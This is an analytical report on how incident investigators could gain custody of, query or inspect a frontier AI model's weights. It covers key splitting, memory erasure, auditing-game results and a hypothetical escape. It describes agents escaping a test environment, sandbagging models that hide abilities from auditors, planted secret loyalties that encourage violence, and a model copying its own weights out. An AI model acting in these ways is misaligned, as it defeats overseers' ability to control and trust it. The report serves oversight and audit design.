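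*Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (Broadbent and Islam, 2019) explains that nobody can prove ordinary data has been deleted, because the holder may have copied it first. *Composably secure device-independent encryption with certified deletion* (2020) points out that a deletion certificate for such data shows at most that the holder deleted one copy.

Broadbent and Islam found an exception for data encoded in quantum states, which in general can't be copied and which change when measured. To certify deletion, the holder has to make a measurement that destroys the information needed to decrypt the data, so getting the key later doesn't help. *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2026) describes a version in which the owner can upload the data from an ordinary computer, although the holder still needs a quantum one.

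Even with the right equipment, this method would suit escrow better than custody, because it protects only data that the holder has not yet been able to read. An investigator has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and anyone who controls the machine can then copy them.

There is a more practical way to show that someone has wiped a particular machine. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) describes a test that works roughly as follows:

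1. The verifier sends the machine enough random data to fill its whole memory.
2. The verifier then sends a key.
3. The machine uses the key to compute a short code from all the random data, and the verifier checks the code.

The key comes last so that the machine can't compute the code early and throw the data away. Filling a 2-terabyte drive with random data would take a few hours on a typical office connection. A machine that had kept 20 gigabytes of weights wouldn't have room for all the data, so it would almost certainly return the wrong code. Some protocols avoid the long transfer by sending a short number from which the machine generates the data.

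A machine can pass an erasure test without erasing its memory if another machine does the work for it. Most protocols therefore assume that the machine is isolated during the test. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) presents three that still work if the machine can communicate with a helper, provided the connection is slow. But no such test can detect a copy on a drive that someone carried out the week before. The test is convincing only if guards have counted every drive that entered the room and made sure that none left.

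### Expiring keys and guarded rooms

Since nobody can prove that a copy was deleted, a custody agreement has to make copying difficult. One method is an expiring key. The weights stay encrypted on the disk, and the machine has to fetch the key from a server each time it starts. When the custody period ends, the server stops providing the key.

An expiring key protects against carelessness, such as someone leaving an old disk in a cupboard. It doesn't stop an investigator who saves the key or the decrypted weights while the machine is running. Whoever controls the server can also end the investigation early, so the developer shouldn't control it alone.

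The copy is safer on a machine that never leaves a guarded room, especially if guards destroy the machine's drives when custody ends. RAND notes that most uses of a model don't require flexible access to the full weights. Analysts could therefore run and alter the model through software that makes the weights hard to copy, while two custodians who must act together keep the file.

### A key that takes three of five people

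Splitting the key among several parties prevents any one of them from opening the copy or blocking access to it. In Adi Shamir's 1979 method, any k of n shares can reconstruct the key, but k − 1 shares reveal nothing about it.

Suppose the key is 42, and any three of five people should be able to recover it. Whoever sets up the system picks two random numbers, here 3 and 2, and uses them to draw a curve:

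f(x) = 42 + 3x + 2x²

The five people receive the curve's values at x = 1 to 5, which are 47, 56, 69, 86 and 107. The key is the value at x = 0. If the first three people meet, they see that their numbers rise by 9 and then by 13. On this kind of curve, the step always changes by the same amount, here 4, so the step before 9 was 5 and the key is 47 − 5 = 42.

Any other three shares also work, with a little more algebra. Two shares are not enough, because a curve of this kind can pass through any two of the points whatever its value at x = 0. Real systems use a much longer key and arithmetic in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock, so that two shares reveal nothing about the key.

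The five holders could be the developer, the investigator, a government AI institute, a retired judge and a commercial escrow company. Any three of them can open the copy. Four of the ten possible groups of three exclude the developer, so the developer can't block access alone. The investigator has to persuade two other holders before opening the copy.

If a thief has a 10% chance of getting each share, and the chances are independent, the thief has about a 0.9% chance of getting at least three of the five. If each holder independently has a 10% chance of losing a share or refusing to use it, the chance that the key becomes unavailable is also about 0.9%. Requiring all five shares would cut the risk of theft to one in 100,000 but raise the risk of a lockout to 41%. The holders should be in different organisations, and preferably in different countries, because otherwise one hacker or government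 could reach three of them at once.

ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, uses a similar rule to protect a master key. At least three of seven trusted people must attend a filmed ceremony before anyone can use the key. In 2020 ICANN postponed a ceremony because a safe wouldn't open, so an investigation on a tight schedule should allow for delays like this.

A split key protects the copy only while the copy is sealed. Once three holders combine their shares, the whole key exists on one machine, so that machine should be in the guarded room. If restarting the machine erases the key, the holders can end access on an agreed date by scheduling a restart and refusing to combine their shares again. Until then, the guards would still have to prevent anyone from copying the key.

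### Whether a short period makes custody safe

If thieves have a constant 10% chance per year of taking the weights from the investigator, their chance over two weeks is

1 − 0.90^(2/52) ≈ 0.4%

Two weeks of custody would therefore add about 0.4 percentage points to the developer's own risk, and eight weeks about 1.6.

But the risk is unlikely to be constant. Attackers who know that a copy will exist for only two weeks have a strong reason to concentrate on those weeks. If that makes theft ten times as likely per week, the risk rises to about 4%. If they put a whole year's effort into the two weeks, the risk could be the full 10%, and the short period would not reduce it at all. However, a difficult break-in can take months to prepare, so keeping the copy briefly in a place that attackers didn't know about beforehand may be safer than the constant rate suggests.

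The calculation also assumes that no copy remains. If there is a 5% chance that the investigator overlooks one, perhaps on a backup drive, and an overlooked copy also has a 10% chance of being stolen each year, the risk of theft would rise by 0.5 percentage points in the first year alone. That is more than the two weeks of custody added.

METR took three weeks to notice the theft of its API key, so a theft of weights could easily go undetected until the custody period ends. Guards and security staff should keep their records and review them after the copy is gone.

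A short custody period gives more protection when the room holding the copy also limits how fast data can leave. At 1 megabit per second, about 151 gigabytes can leave in two weeks, which is under 8% of a 2-terabyte model. Even determined attackers could not take more than that without another way to get the data out.

### The facility

The room's computers should have no connection to the internet or to the investigator's office network. This also protects the outside world from the model. OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment through the internal store that supplied their software. An investigator should load all the software the model needs before starting it, so that the model has no such store to attack. Results could leave over a single link that limits outgoing data, or on a drive after someone has checked every file.

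The 25 H100 chips needed to hold a trillion-weight model usually come in servers of eight, so the room would need four servers. Retraining all the weights takes far more memory, because common training methods also store information about how each weight is changing. At about 16 bytes per weight, retraining would take 16 terabytes, which requires 200 chips. For many experiments, investigators could instead train a small add-on and leave the original weights fixed, which takes little more memory than running the model.

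There seems to be no public figure for the cost of such a facility. At an assumed price of $300,000 per server, four servers would cost $1.2 million, and the 25 needed for full retraining would cost $7.5 million. Renting 32 chips for two weeks at an assumed $3 per chip per hour would cost about $32,000, but the weights would be in another company's data centre.

Staff may cost more than computers in the long run. Guarding one door around the clock takes about five full-time guards. Vetting staff can take months, so it has to happen before an incident. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the term "clean teams" for people who see confidential information but take no part in their organisation's competitive decisions. An investigator could adopt a similar rule and bar anyone who handles one developer's weights from advising another. It would probably make sense for several investigators to share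 a permanent facility that holds no weights between cases.

### Who has held a developer's weights

At least one developer has already let a government body run secret weights on the government's own computer. *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026) describes how an OpenAI representative came to Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, in May 2025 with armed security and locked metal briefcases. The briefcases contained the weights of OpenAI's o3 model, according to the passage quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that August that o3 was running on its Venado supercomputer, which is on a classified network.

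OpenAI had by then made o3 available to customers but had not released its weights. The laboratory wanted the model for national security research and was not investigating OpenAI. The case still shows that a developer can accept an outsider it trusts holding a copy of its weights, at a site with armed guards and an isolated network.

There appears to be no public record of an incident investigator, an evaluator or a government AI institute holding the weights of an unreleased frontier model. Secret arrangements could exist, but published ones generally give access to the model rather than a copy of its weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes black-box access as typical of outside evaluations. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* says that NIST's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI provided for access to major new models before and after release.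 NIST could have such access without receiving the weights.

A US executive order from June 2026 comes closer to a time-limited arrangement. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the order asks participating developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before selected partners receive them. Participation is voluntary, the access is for testing before release, and it need not involve a copy of the weights.

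The same article proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, help assess the government's standards for testing models. These centres have secure facilities and technical staff, and restrictions on their outside work mean they don't depend on developers for money. They might be suitable places to hold weights after an incident. But the centres named in the proposal work under contract to the Defense Department, so they would be less suitable if the department had used the model or had a stake in the findings.

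### The model that OpenAI sealed

The model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face is an example of preservation without custody. OpenAI says it had locked down the weights of the whole model family by 23 July and stopped training and using the model and its derivatives two days later. It moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began to encrypt them with new keys. OpenAI told METR that not even its own researchers could query the model.

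On 29 July, the day METR's team arrived, OpenAI shut down another checkpoint from the same family, which it had missed earlier because it was getting little use. The checkpoint had kept running on OpenAI's own systems for six days after a serious incident, so it is hard to be confident that an investigator would find every copy when a custody period ends.

Sealing the model was sensible, but no outsider is publicly known to hold a key, a copy or a hash of the file. OpenAI can decide alone when to open it, and its report allows for switching models back on in restricted environments. An outsider could not independently verify that a model OpenAI later presented was the one it had sealed.

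OpenAI could have computed the hashes in front of METR's team and divided the key among five holders without running the model. An investigator could then have opened the copy months later, in a room secure enough to contain the model, and tested whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. METR had no chance to test this.

Preserved evidence is also of little use if investigators don't know about it or can't open it. According to METR, OpenAI attested that switching to a new software store on 6 July erased the agents' earlier messages. OpenAI reports that it preserved the old store's data when it took that store offline on 5 July. Both accounts could be true if the new store started empty and the old data survived elsewhere. In that case, the messages may still exist, though METR saw only one transcript from before the switch.

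### Flight recorders

Air accident investigators routinely take custody of evidence. In the United States, an airline must preserve the flight recorders until the NTSB takes them, and the NTSB then reads them in its own laboratory. The airline and the manufacturer can send experts to help, but they can't decide which minutes of the recording the investigators receive.

Investigators sometimes use another country's laboratory. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, the Ethiopian authorities sent the recorders to the BEA, the French accident investigation agency. Germany's agency had declined the work because it lacked the right software. The BEA extracted the cockpit audio, gave it to the Ethiopian investigators, and said it hadn't listened to the recording. Investigators of an AI incident could similarly ask a specialist laboratory to host a model and run their tests without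 reading the results.

Investigators can take custody only of evidence that still exists, so someone has to preserve it first. In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines plane in flight. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound, and it recorded over the accident because nobody switched it off in time. AI logs that expire after 30 days can also be lost if nobody stops the deletion in time.

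A flight recording is closer to a transcript than to a set of weights. It may contain distressing or embarrassing material, but a thief can't use it to build an aircraft. The comparison is therefore a much stronger argument for giving investigators complete transcripts than for giving them the model. Airlines must also install recorders before any accident. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be a duty to keep full transcripts and to deposit a hash of every model in use.

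### Split samples

Chemical weapons inspectors can take samples away for analysis, but the inspected state has the right to keep a portion of each one or take a duplicate, so it can run its own tests if it disputes the result. At least two laboratories approved by the OPCW must do any off-site analysis, and they must return whatever they don't use. The OPCW typically also sends control samples, some clean and some with known chemicals added, so that a laboratory can't just report what it expects to find.

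With an AI model, the developer keeps the original, and matching hashes can show that the investigator's copy is the same file. An investigator could apply the idea of control samples by giving its analysts three models with neutral labels, such as the incident model, the repaired version and an older model without the fault. Analysts who didn't know which was which would be less likely to treat every odd answer as evidence of the fault.

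Using two laboratories is riskier for AI models than for chemicals. A few grams of soil reveal little about a factory, but each copy of the weights is the whole model, so a second laboratory would be another place to steal it from. Two teams could instead work separately in the same guarded room, using one copy, and compare their results only at the end.

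## How much investigative power each arrangement gives up

Investigative power has two parts, and the arrangements can be compared on each. Reach is the range of questions an investigator can answer, and reliability is how far the investigator can trust the answers if the developer is mistaken or dishonest. An investigator who holds a copy of the weights can run any test on the model, but the copy contains no logs, so it may not show what the model did on the day of the incident. An investigator in the developer's office may read every log and still not know whether someone has edited them.

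A method that covers more questions may give less reliable answers. A hash deposited before the incident shows only whether a file has changed, but the result doesn't depend on the developer's honesty. Staff interviews can cover almost anything, but staff may misremember or lie.

Researchers can measure reach by planting a hidden flaw in a model and counting how often a team of auditors finds it. They also have to count false alarms, since a team that calls every model flawed will never miss a flawed one. Experiments rarely measure reliability, because doing so requires someone to play a dishonest developer.

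### Auditing games

In 2025 Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in how its answers were scored, and asked four teams to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams succeeded. According to Goyal and colleagues, the team that failed could only query the model, while the successful auditors had its weights and training data. The result suggests that deeper access helps, but one query-only team is too few to measure how much.

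The UK's AISI ran a harder auditing game later that year, using models that deliberately do badly on tests. A model like this could mislead an investigator who wants to know whether it was capable of causing the harm. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how one team prepared five models for another team to examine. Two of the models hid their abilities unless the prompt contained a secret trigger. The other three did not hide theirs, but two of them had odd habits, such as double negatives or sudden changes of language, that could make them look as if they did.

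The auditors had the weights of all five models from the start but at first weren't allowed to train the models. After 160 person-hours, they had classified one model correctly. They had wrongly flagged all three honest models and missed one of the two that were hiding something. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they got two of the five right, while random guessing would typically get two or three.

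Queries failed to expose Cedar, the dishonest model the auditors cleared, because its makers had trained it to imitate a real, weaker model, down to the probability of each word, so its wrong answers looked like honest mistakes. Cedar was exposed when its scores jumped after the auditors trained it on a single correct answer. The same method helped them clear one of the honest models, but they didn't have time to try it on every task, and they dropped their correct accusation against the other dishonest model.

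Taylor and colleagues found that one correct example was enough to restore full performance in both dishonest models. It also improved some of the honest ones, so a jump in scores doesn't prove that a model was dishonest. The game suggests that an incident investigator may gain little from holding the weights without also being able to alter them. A fine-tuning interface could let the investigator do much of that without taking custody of the weights.

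*AuditBench* covers many more models. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, invented references or a subtle preference for Russia's interests. They also trained them not to confess. An AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, then investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

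| Tools given to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a second AI that writes many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a second AI that makes the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a second AI that chooses the first words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus changes to internal values meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

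The three best tools don't need the weights, but they do need features that ordinary customers may not have, such as the ability to write part of the model's reply. An investigator with query-only access should therefore ask for these features, which seem to reveal little of the developer's secret information compared with the model's internal values.

Tools that read or changed a model's internal values raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on some models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions. On models given the stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone. On the hardest group of models, no tool of any kind beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

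This doesn't necessarily contradict the results of Anthropic's game. The agent had no access to training data, and it used its tools poorly. It never used the basic text-continuation tool in two-thirds of the runs where it was available. Sometimes a tool's output clearly indicated the planted behaviour and the agent misread it. A better investigator might get more out of the internal values, so the low scores reflect this agent's skill as much as the value of white-box access.

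### Training data and leads

The case for training data is somewhat stronger. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three sizes of the open model Qwen to favour one politician. When a user held extreme views that would help this politician, the model encouraged the user to act on them, even by violence. It did so in about 70% of the test conversations that met this condition and almost never in others, including similar conversations about other politicians.

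The researchers then questioned the models with five fixed techniques, collecting 30 answers for each combination of model, technique and level of knowledge. An auditor who didn't know whom the model served never detected the loyalty, even when told what kind of user would set it off. Knowing the politician's name raised the detection rate to at most 17%, and for many combinations it stayed at zero. With only 30 answers, a technique that works 9% of the time would still fail every time in about one of every 17 sets of 30. But the pattern was the same across all the models.

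Too strong a lead caused a different problem, false positives. An automated auditor given both the politician and the trigger brought out the loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of its audits of the three main models. But it also got loyal-looking answers from models nobody had tampered with, in 70% of audits for the smallest one. An investigator who suspects a plot and asks questions inviting the model to join it needs to ask a clean model the same questions.

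The training data gave the loyalty away more easily. Lamerton and Roger drew 100 random conversations from each training set and had an AI model rate how worrying each one was. This picked out planted examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, although it also raised more false alarms at that level. The chance that 100 random conversations contain none of the planted ones is then

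0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

A real culprit might need far fewer examples. Lamerton and Roger cite research in which around 250 documents were enough to plant a trigger in models with up to 13 billion weights. If those 250 were hidden among 10 million, the investigator would have to read about 120,000 random documents for a 95% chance of finding at least one. An AI model could read that many, but getting a truly random sample would be harder because the developer may have already removed the documents.

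### When data and computing can replace access

A developer that refuses deeper access may offer more queries or more computing power instead. Goyal and colleagues tested how well these substitute for deeper access. They trained detectors (small neural networks that act as the auditor) on three auditing tasks, varying how many of the model's internal layers the detector could see, how many queries it could use, and how large the detector was. They repeated each combination 64 times.

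In the first task, the detector estimated how differently a model treats two groups. If a model approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap is 0.15. Goyal and colleagues used 1,650 small classifiers (models that only answer yes or no) and between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate. With a reasonably large detector, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is the difference between two averages of the model's answers, so the auditor can estimate it from the answers alone.

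The second task is closer to auditing a dishonest developer. The auditor sends a question, and the developer sometimes returns the model's answer to a different question. Goyal and colleagues scored the detectors on a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). A detector given only the yes-or-no answers stayed at about 0.5, regardless of its size or the number of queries. The score rose by 0.08 on average when the detector was given how strongly the model leaned towards its answer, by 0.06 with the last internal layer and by another 0.05 with the first. Using more than about 100 queries per model added little.

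In this task nothing could replace access, but even full access brought the average score only to about 0.7. The developer in the experiment also wasn't trying very hard, since it passed on the other question's real internal values. A developer that also altered those values, or used another model, might have been harder to catch.

The third task was to tell lies from honest answers in four open language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. Some instructions told the models to deceive, and the detector saw the question and the answer but not the instructions. On average, the layer closest to the output raised the score by 0.13, and each additional layer raised it by 0.01 or less.

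| What the detector had | Average score |
|---|---|
| Text and word probabilities from 3,000 answers | 0.90 |
| The same for 100 answers, plus one internal layer | 0.92 |
| The same for 3,000 answers, plus one internal layer | 0.98 |

One layer therefore helped more than having thirty times as much data, except with Mistral's model, where more data could make up for the missing layers.

For each answer, the detector used only 256 numbers from that layer. At two bytes per number, 3,000 answers come to about 1.5 megabytes, which an enclave or a developer's interface could release without revealing much of the model. On this task, an investigator would get most of the benefit of white-box access without having access to the weights.

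The detectors had mostly learned to recognise one kind of lie. With full access and all the data, they scored 0.99 on lies the models told under instruction, but averaged only 0.67 on other kinds. When a model gave a wrong answer because a question seemed dangerous, the detectors were close to chance for two of the models. More data often made this worse. An investigator who trains a lie detector on staged lies can't assume it will work on answers from an incident.

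### What planted flaws leave out

The researchers planted the flaws in these experiments, and it is unclear how closely they resemble flaws that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones, because narrow training of this kind changes a small and readable part of the model. Taylor and colleagues point out that planted flaws may also be harder to find. Their dishonest models had learned to underperform without reasoning about it, so there was no incriminating chain of thought to read, whereas a model whose dishonesty was not planted might write its plan down.

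The auditors also started without knowing what was wrong with the model, while an incident investigator usually has a transcript of the misbehaviour and wants to know the cause. The transcript should help a lot with queries, because it gives the investigator a prompt that has produced the misbehaviour at least once. It helps less with finding the cause. The auditors only had to identify the planted behaviour, whereas an investigator usually knows the behaviour already and has to explain it.

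The classifiers in the first two tasks had five inputs and fewer than a thousand weights each, and the detectors learned from more than a thousand models for which the researchers knew the true answers. A real incident involves one model, with perhaps a billion times as many weights, and nobody knows the true answer. None of these experiments involved an agent that worked for hours, and none compared on-site inspection, query-only access, enclaves and custody.

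Investigators could at least measure their own performance before an incident. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) offers a useful design, in which GPT-6 Astra looked for flaws in 32 medical prediction models. The researchers put each flaw in a hidden layer of software between the auditor and the model, and first checked that flawed and clean models replied in exactly the same format, so only the predictions could reveal a flaw. They also let the auditor examine two clean models with the weights available. An institute could do something similar with larger models and have separate teams look for the same flaw, one through queries, one in an enclave and one with a copy of the model.

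### Three ways to grade access

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for evaluators, which they match to standards in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI:

- Level 1 is black-box access with basic information. It includes raw reasoning, earlier checkpoints, a helpful-only model and the ability to switch off filters.
- Level 2 adds fine-tuning, word probabilities, the filters' responses and details of the developer's own tests.
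- Level 3 adds all internal values, a detailed breakdown of the training data, and full internal reports.

Evaluators would have at least 20 working days at the first two levels and longer at the third. Charnock and colleagues expect evaluators who have three weeks or less to find mostly obvious flaws.

Charnock and colleagues also argue that different aspects of access can't replace each other, while Goyal and colleagues found that more queries and computing could replace access to internal layers when the answer lay in the model's outputs. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the two papers mostly discuss different problems. Charnock and colleagues are concerned with hidden triggers, which queries may not reveal even if the evaluator has the whole training set. They accept that deeper access can partly make up for a short deadline. An investigator who is offered more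 queries instead of more access should ask whether outputs could settle the question.

*Frontier AI Auditing* defines four assurance levels for audits of a whole company, based on how confident auditors can be in their conclusions rather than how much access they have. The levels also describe what auditors could still miss.

| Level | Typical time and access | What could still escape the auditors |
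|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; queries, raw reasoning, some documents | Any deliberate concealment |
| 2 | Months; some internal values, samples of training logs, interviews | Skilled fraud, undisclosed training runs |
| 3 | Years; all models and training data, authority to examine anything | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion |
| 4 | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, tests of hardware, unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody foresaw |

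The paper loosely estimates that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026 it considered level 4 infeasible. An incident investigation is narrower than an audit of a company, so it may reach firm conclusions sooner. But an eight-week investigation that uses records supplied by the developer looks most like level 2, where auditors assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them.

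The matrix by Hurel and colleagues rates each type of access as a high, medium or low risk for each of several threats. Permission to change the model's internals is the riskiest type overall, while queries and test results are the least risky. Permission to read the internals carries a high risk of model theft, and access to training data carries a high risk that someone will reconstruct the developer's methods. Hurel and colleagues, whose project Google supported, based the ratings on workshops and published cases and call them only indicative.

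The matrix leaves out where the access takes place, which affects the risks. An investigator who retrains a separate copy can't damage the model that customers use, so the main danger in changing the internals nearly disappears. But the risk of theft grows if the copy is in the investigator's own building. Training data poses another difficulty because it may be the best evidence of an incident's cause but also reveals a lot about the developer's methods.

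### Four arrangements against five questions

The table below assumes that the investigator uses each arrangement alone and that the developer keeps to the agreement. Query-only access means queries without logs, and custody means a copy of the weights without training data. "E" marks entries that rest mainly on an experiment or a real case, and "R" marks those that rest on reasoning.

| Question | On-site inspection | Query-only access | Secure enclave | Time-limited custody |
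|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Mostly, if the logs are complete (E) | No (R) | Only for questions prepared in advance (R) | No (R) |
| Which model did it? | Partly, with an early hash (R) | Weakly; careless swaps show up (E) | Partly, with an early hash (R) | Partly, with an early hash (R) |
| Would it happen again? | Yes, if the developer lets the model run (R) | Often, but hidden triggers can escape (E) | Yes, for prepared prompts (R) | Yes, including after retraining (E) |
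| What in training caused it? | Best chance, if training records are open (R) | Rarely (E) | Can test a suspected batch of data (R) | Rarely, without the data (R) |
| Was evidence withheld or altered? | Some gaps show up (E) | No (R) | Only changes to files with early hashes (R) | Only changes to files with early hashes (R) |

The evidence for on-site inspection comes from METR's work at OpenAI, which reconstructed much of the attack and showed that the team's first set of transcripts was incomplete. For query-only access, tests on commercial services have exposed altered models, but the experiments with planted flaws show that a narrow trigger can easily escape detection. The entry on retraining is based on AISI's game. The enclave column is based on reasoning alone, because the pilots involved ordinary tests and nobody was looking for the cause of an incident.

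An early hash gets only a "partly" because the developer's own logs still have to connect the file to the incident.

Custody lets an investigator answer only one of the table's five questions well, fewer than its danger might suggest. On-site inspection covers the most questions, but most of the answers depend on records that the developer controls. If an investigator can have only one arrangement and has no reason to suspect the developer, on-site inspection is usually the best choice.

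### An escaped model

Suppose a developer reports on a Monday that its newest model escaped over the weekend by copying its own weights to rented servers in another country. The developer asks the government for two emergency measures: an order for the cloud company to cut off the servers, and a six-month ban on training similar models, which would also apply to its competitors. The developer had deposited a hash of the model a month earlier, and it offers an investigator eight weeks of cooperation.

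At the company's premises, the investigator finds a transcript in which the model, told to keep a long task running, came across a password in a shared file and started a transfer. The network log shows a transfer of 2 terabytes, which is the size of the weights. An engineer explains how the password got there. The investigator now has a plausible account of what happened, but can't tell whether it was a rare event.

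With query-only access, the investigator replays the situation 300 times in a simulation, and the model tries to copy itself in 12. The true rate of attempts is probably between 2% and 7%. This shows that the model is inclined to escape, but not that it escaped at the weekend.

The investigator suspects one line in the system prompt, "never let the task stop", and uses an enclave to test it privately. The enclave confirms that the weights match the deposited hash. The model attempts the transfer in 80 of 2,000 runs with the line and in 6 of 2,000 without it, so the line evidently made an escape much more likely.

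An investigator who holds a copy of the model could retrain the repaired version to check whether the unwanted behavior is gone. This check matters before the model goes back into use, but it isn't urgent.

The government's most pressing question is whether a copy is running on those servers. None of the four arrangements can settle this, but the cloud company can, because its records show who rented the machines, how they paid and whether 2 terabytes arrived. If the police seize a server, an expert can compute the hash of the file on it and compare it with the deposited hash. This evidence is the hardest for the developer to fake, so the investigator should ask for it on the first day.

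### If the developer may have staged the escape

A six-month ban would hurt a competitor that was about to overtake the developer, so the developer has a possible motive for staging the escape. It could have done this in several ways, which leave different traces.

An employee could have copied the weights and written a false transcript to blame the model. The replays might then show that the model almost never tries to escape. The investigator could also run the transcript through the weights in an enclave to check whether the model would have been likely to write it. A forger could pass this second test by having the model write the transcript.

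An employee could instead have told the model to escape and then deleted the instruction from the log. The replays would again show a low escape rate, because the investigator wouldn't know to include the instruction. But a low rate is weak evidence of fraud, since rare events also happen by accident. If confronted with it, the developer would attribute the escape to unlucky circumstances.

The developer could also have trained the model to escape in exactly this situation. Every test of the model would then support the false story. The replays would reproduce the escape, the words would fit the weights, and the hash would match if the developer did this training before depositing it. Custody would make this worse by letting the investigator run every possible test and become more confident in the wrong answer.

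To catch this, the investigator has to examine how the model was trained. Earlier checkpoints could show that the habit appeared suddenly, after a stage of training that would not be expected to produce it. The work on secret loyalties suggests that a search of the training data could find the planted examples. But a developer that planted them would be unlikely to hand them over, so the search is convincing only if the developer had committed to the data as well as the weights before the incident.

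Employees may be a better source than files, because staging an escape probably takes several of them. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends protected channels and rewards for whistleblowers. It also recommends that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason. An investigator should apply that rule carefully, because it can be reasonable for a company to refuse to let a poorly guarded non-profit hold the weights. But it is hard to think of a good reason to refuse a supervised look at the checkpoints.

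The government can treat the two requests differently. Cutting off the servers does little harm if the story is false, and could be vital if it is true. A dishonest developer would want the ban, so the government should demand much stronger evidence for it, with at least some coming from sources other than the developer.

### If the investigator answers to a rival state

Now suppose the developer is honest, but the servers are in a rival state that wants its own investigators to examine the model before it agrees to anything. There seems to be no public example of an AI model being investigated this way, so this version is based on reasoning rather than a real case.

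Custody is out of the question because it would give the model to the rival state whose intelligence service the developer most fears will steal it. Full on-site inspection is hardly better, because the inspectors would remember what they read about training methods, and no rule restricting where they work next would apply to them. Even answers to queries could be sensitive, since they would show the rival how good the model is at breaking into computers.

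Investigators are left with a short list of yes-or-no questions, agreed in advance. An enclave could confirm that the model on the developer's machines matches the deposited hash, and that it attempts to escape in more than 1% of replays. The two states would struggle to find a machine they both trust, since one of them probably has more influence over the chip maker, and either could attack the hardware. They might put the machine in a third country, guard it jointly, and limit its output with a simple device that both sides had inspected.

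The rival would learn whether the story was consistent, but little about why the model escaped. It would also have good reason to suspect staging, and the answers to the agreed questions couldn't rule that out. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes its highest level, "treaty-grade", for this kind of distrust, but nobody can yet provide that level. Because the servers are on its own territory, the rival can seize them and check the file against the hash without anyone's permission, an advantage domestic investigators lack. The developer would want the rival to promise not to keep the file, but as with any copy, nobody could prove that it had been deleted.

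### If an answer is needed within 48 hours

With a short deadline, nobody could set up a guarded room in time, and an enclave would be useful only if both sides had approved a general replay program before the incident.

The investigator can still visit and send queries. Judging by METR's first visit to OpenAI, two days on the premises would probably establish little more than the rough sequence of events. With a limit of 100 runs a day, the investigator could run 200 replays over those two days, enough for a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in at least 1.5% of runs. The developer should lift that limit, which would take only one decision.

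Two days is too short to find the cause in training or rule out a skilled fraud. The cloud company may be able to say within hours whether the data arrived, which is enough to decide whether to cut off the servers. The government could make any emergency order expire after two weeks unless the investigator confirms its basis. A developer that had staged the escape would then gain two weeks at most, and would have to maintain the deception while the investigator looked more closely.

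### Using the arrangements in stages

With eight weeks and no hostile state, the investigator could use the arrangements in an order that leaves the most dangerous one until last:

1. In the first hours, the developer seals the model, the checkpoints and the training records, and computes their hashes in front of a witness. The investigator asks the cloud company for its records.
2. In the first week, the investigator reads logs and interviews staff at the developer's premises, and starts replays through an interface.
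3. In the following weeks, the investigator moves the tests that would reveal a suspicion into an enclave.
4. If an important question still needs free experiments on the weights, the investigator opens a copy in a guarded room for a fixed period.

The early stages make the later ones more useful. The logs supply the prompts for the replays, and the replays show which suspicions are worth writing an enclave program to test. By the fourth stage the investigator can state exactly what the copy is for, so two weeks with it may be enough. In many cases the investigator won't need the fourth stage, so no one will make the second copy that developers fear.

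A combination is also more reliable, provided that the evidence comes from different hands. Suppose that a false story has a 30% chance of surviving each of three checks. If the checks are independent, the chance that it survives all three is

0.3³ = 2.7%

If all three rely on the same forged logs, the chance could be close to 30%, and the two extra checks would have added only work. A developer can defeat transcript reading, prompt replay and weight testing with one lie, because it supplies the material for all three. The cloud company's records, a hash deposited a month earlier and a private conversation with an engineer are much harder to corrupt together.

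Sometimes a single arrangement is enough. If the logs show that an employee pasted the wrong password into a prompt, and the victim's records match, investigators may need only a few days on the premises. More stages would take longer and create more opportunities for a leak.

Even after all four stages, a careful developer could hide some things. It could have deleted training records before anyone recorded that they existed, run a second model that appears in none of its logs, or given an instruction aloud. It could also have planted a behaviour in the model, removed the examples that taught it from the training data, and committed only to the cleaned version. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests looking for hidden models by accounting for all the computing a company uses, so that an unexplained gap would show that something is missing. An investigator who arrives after the incident can't create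 those accounts, so this works only if someone was already keeping them.
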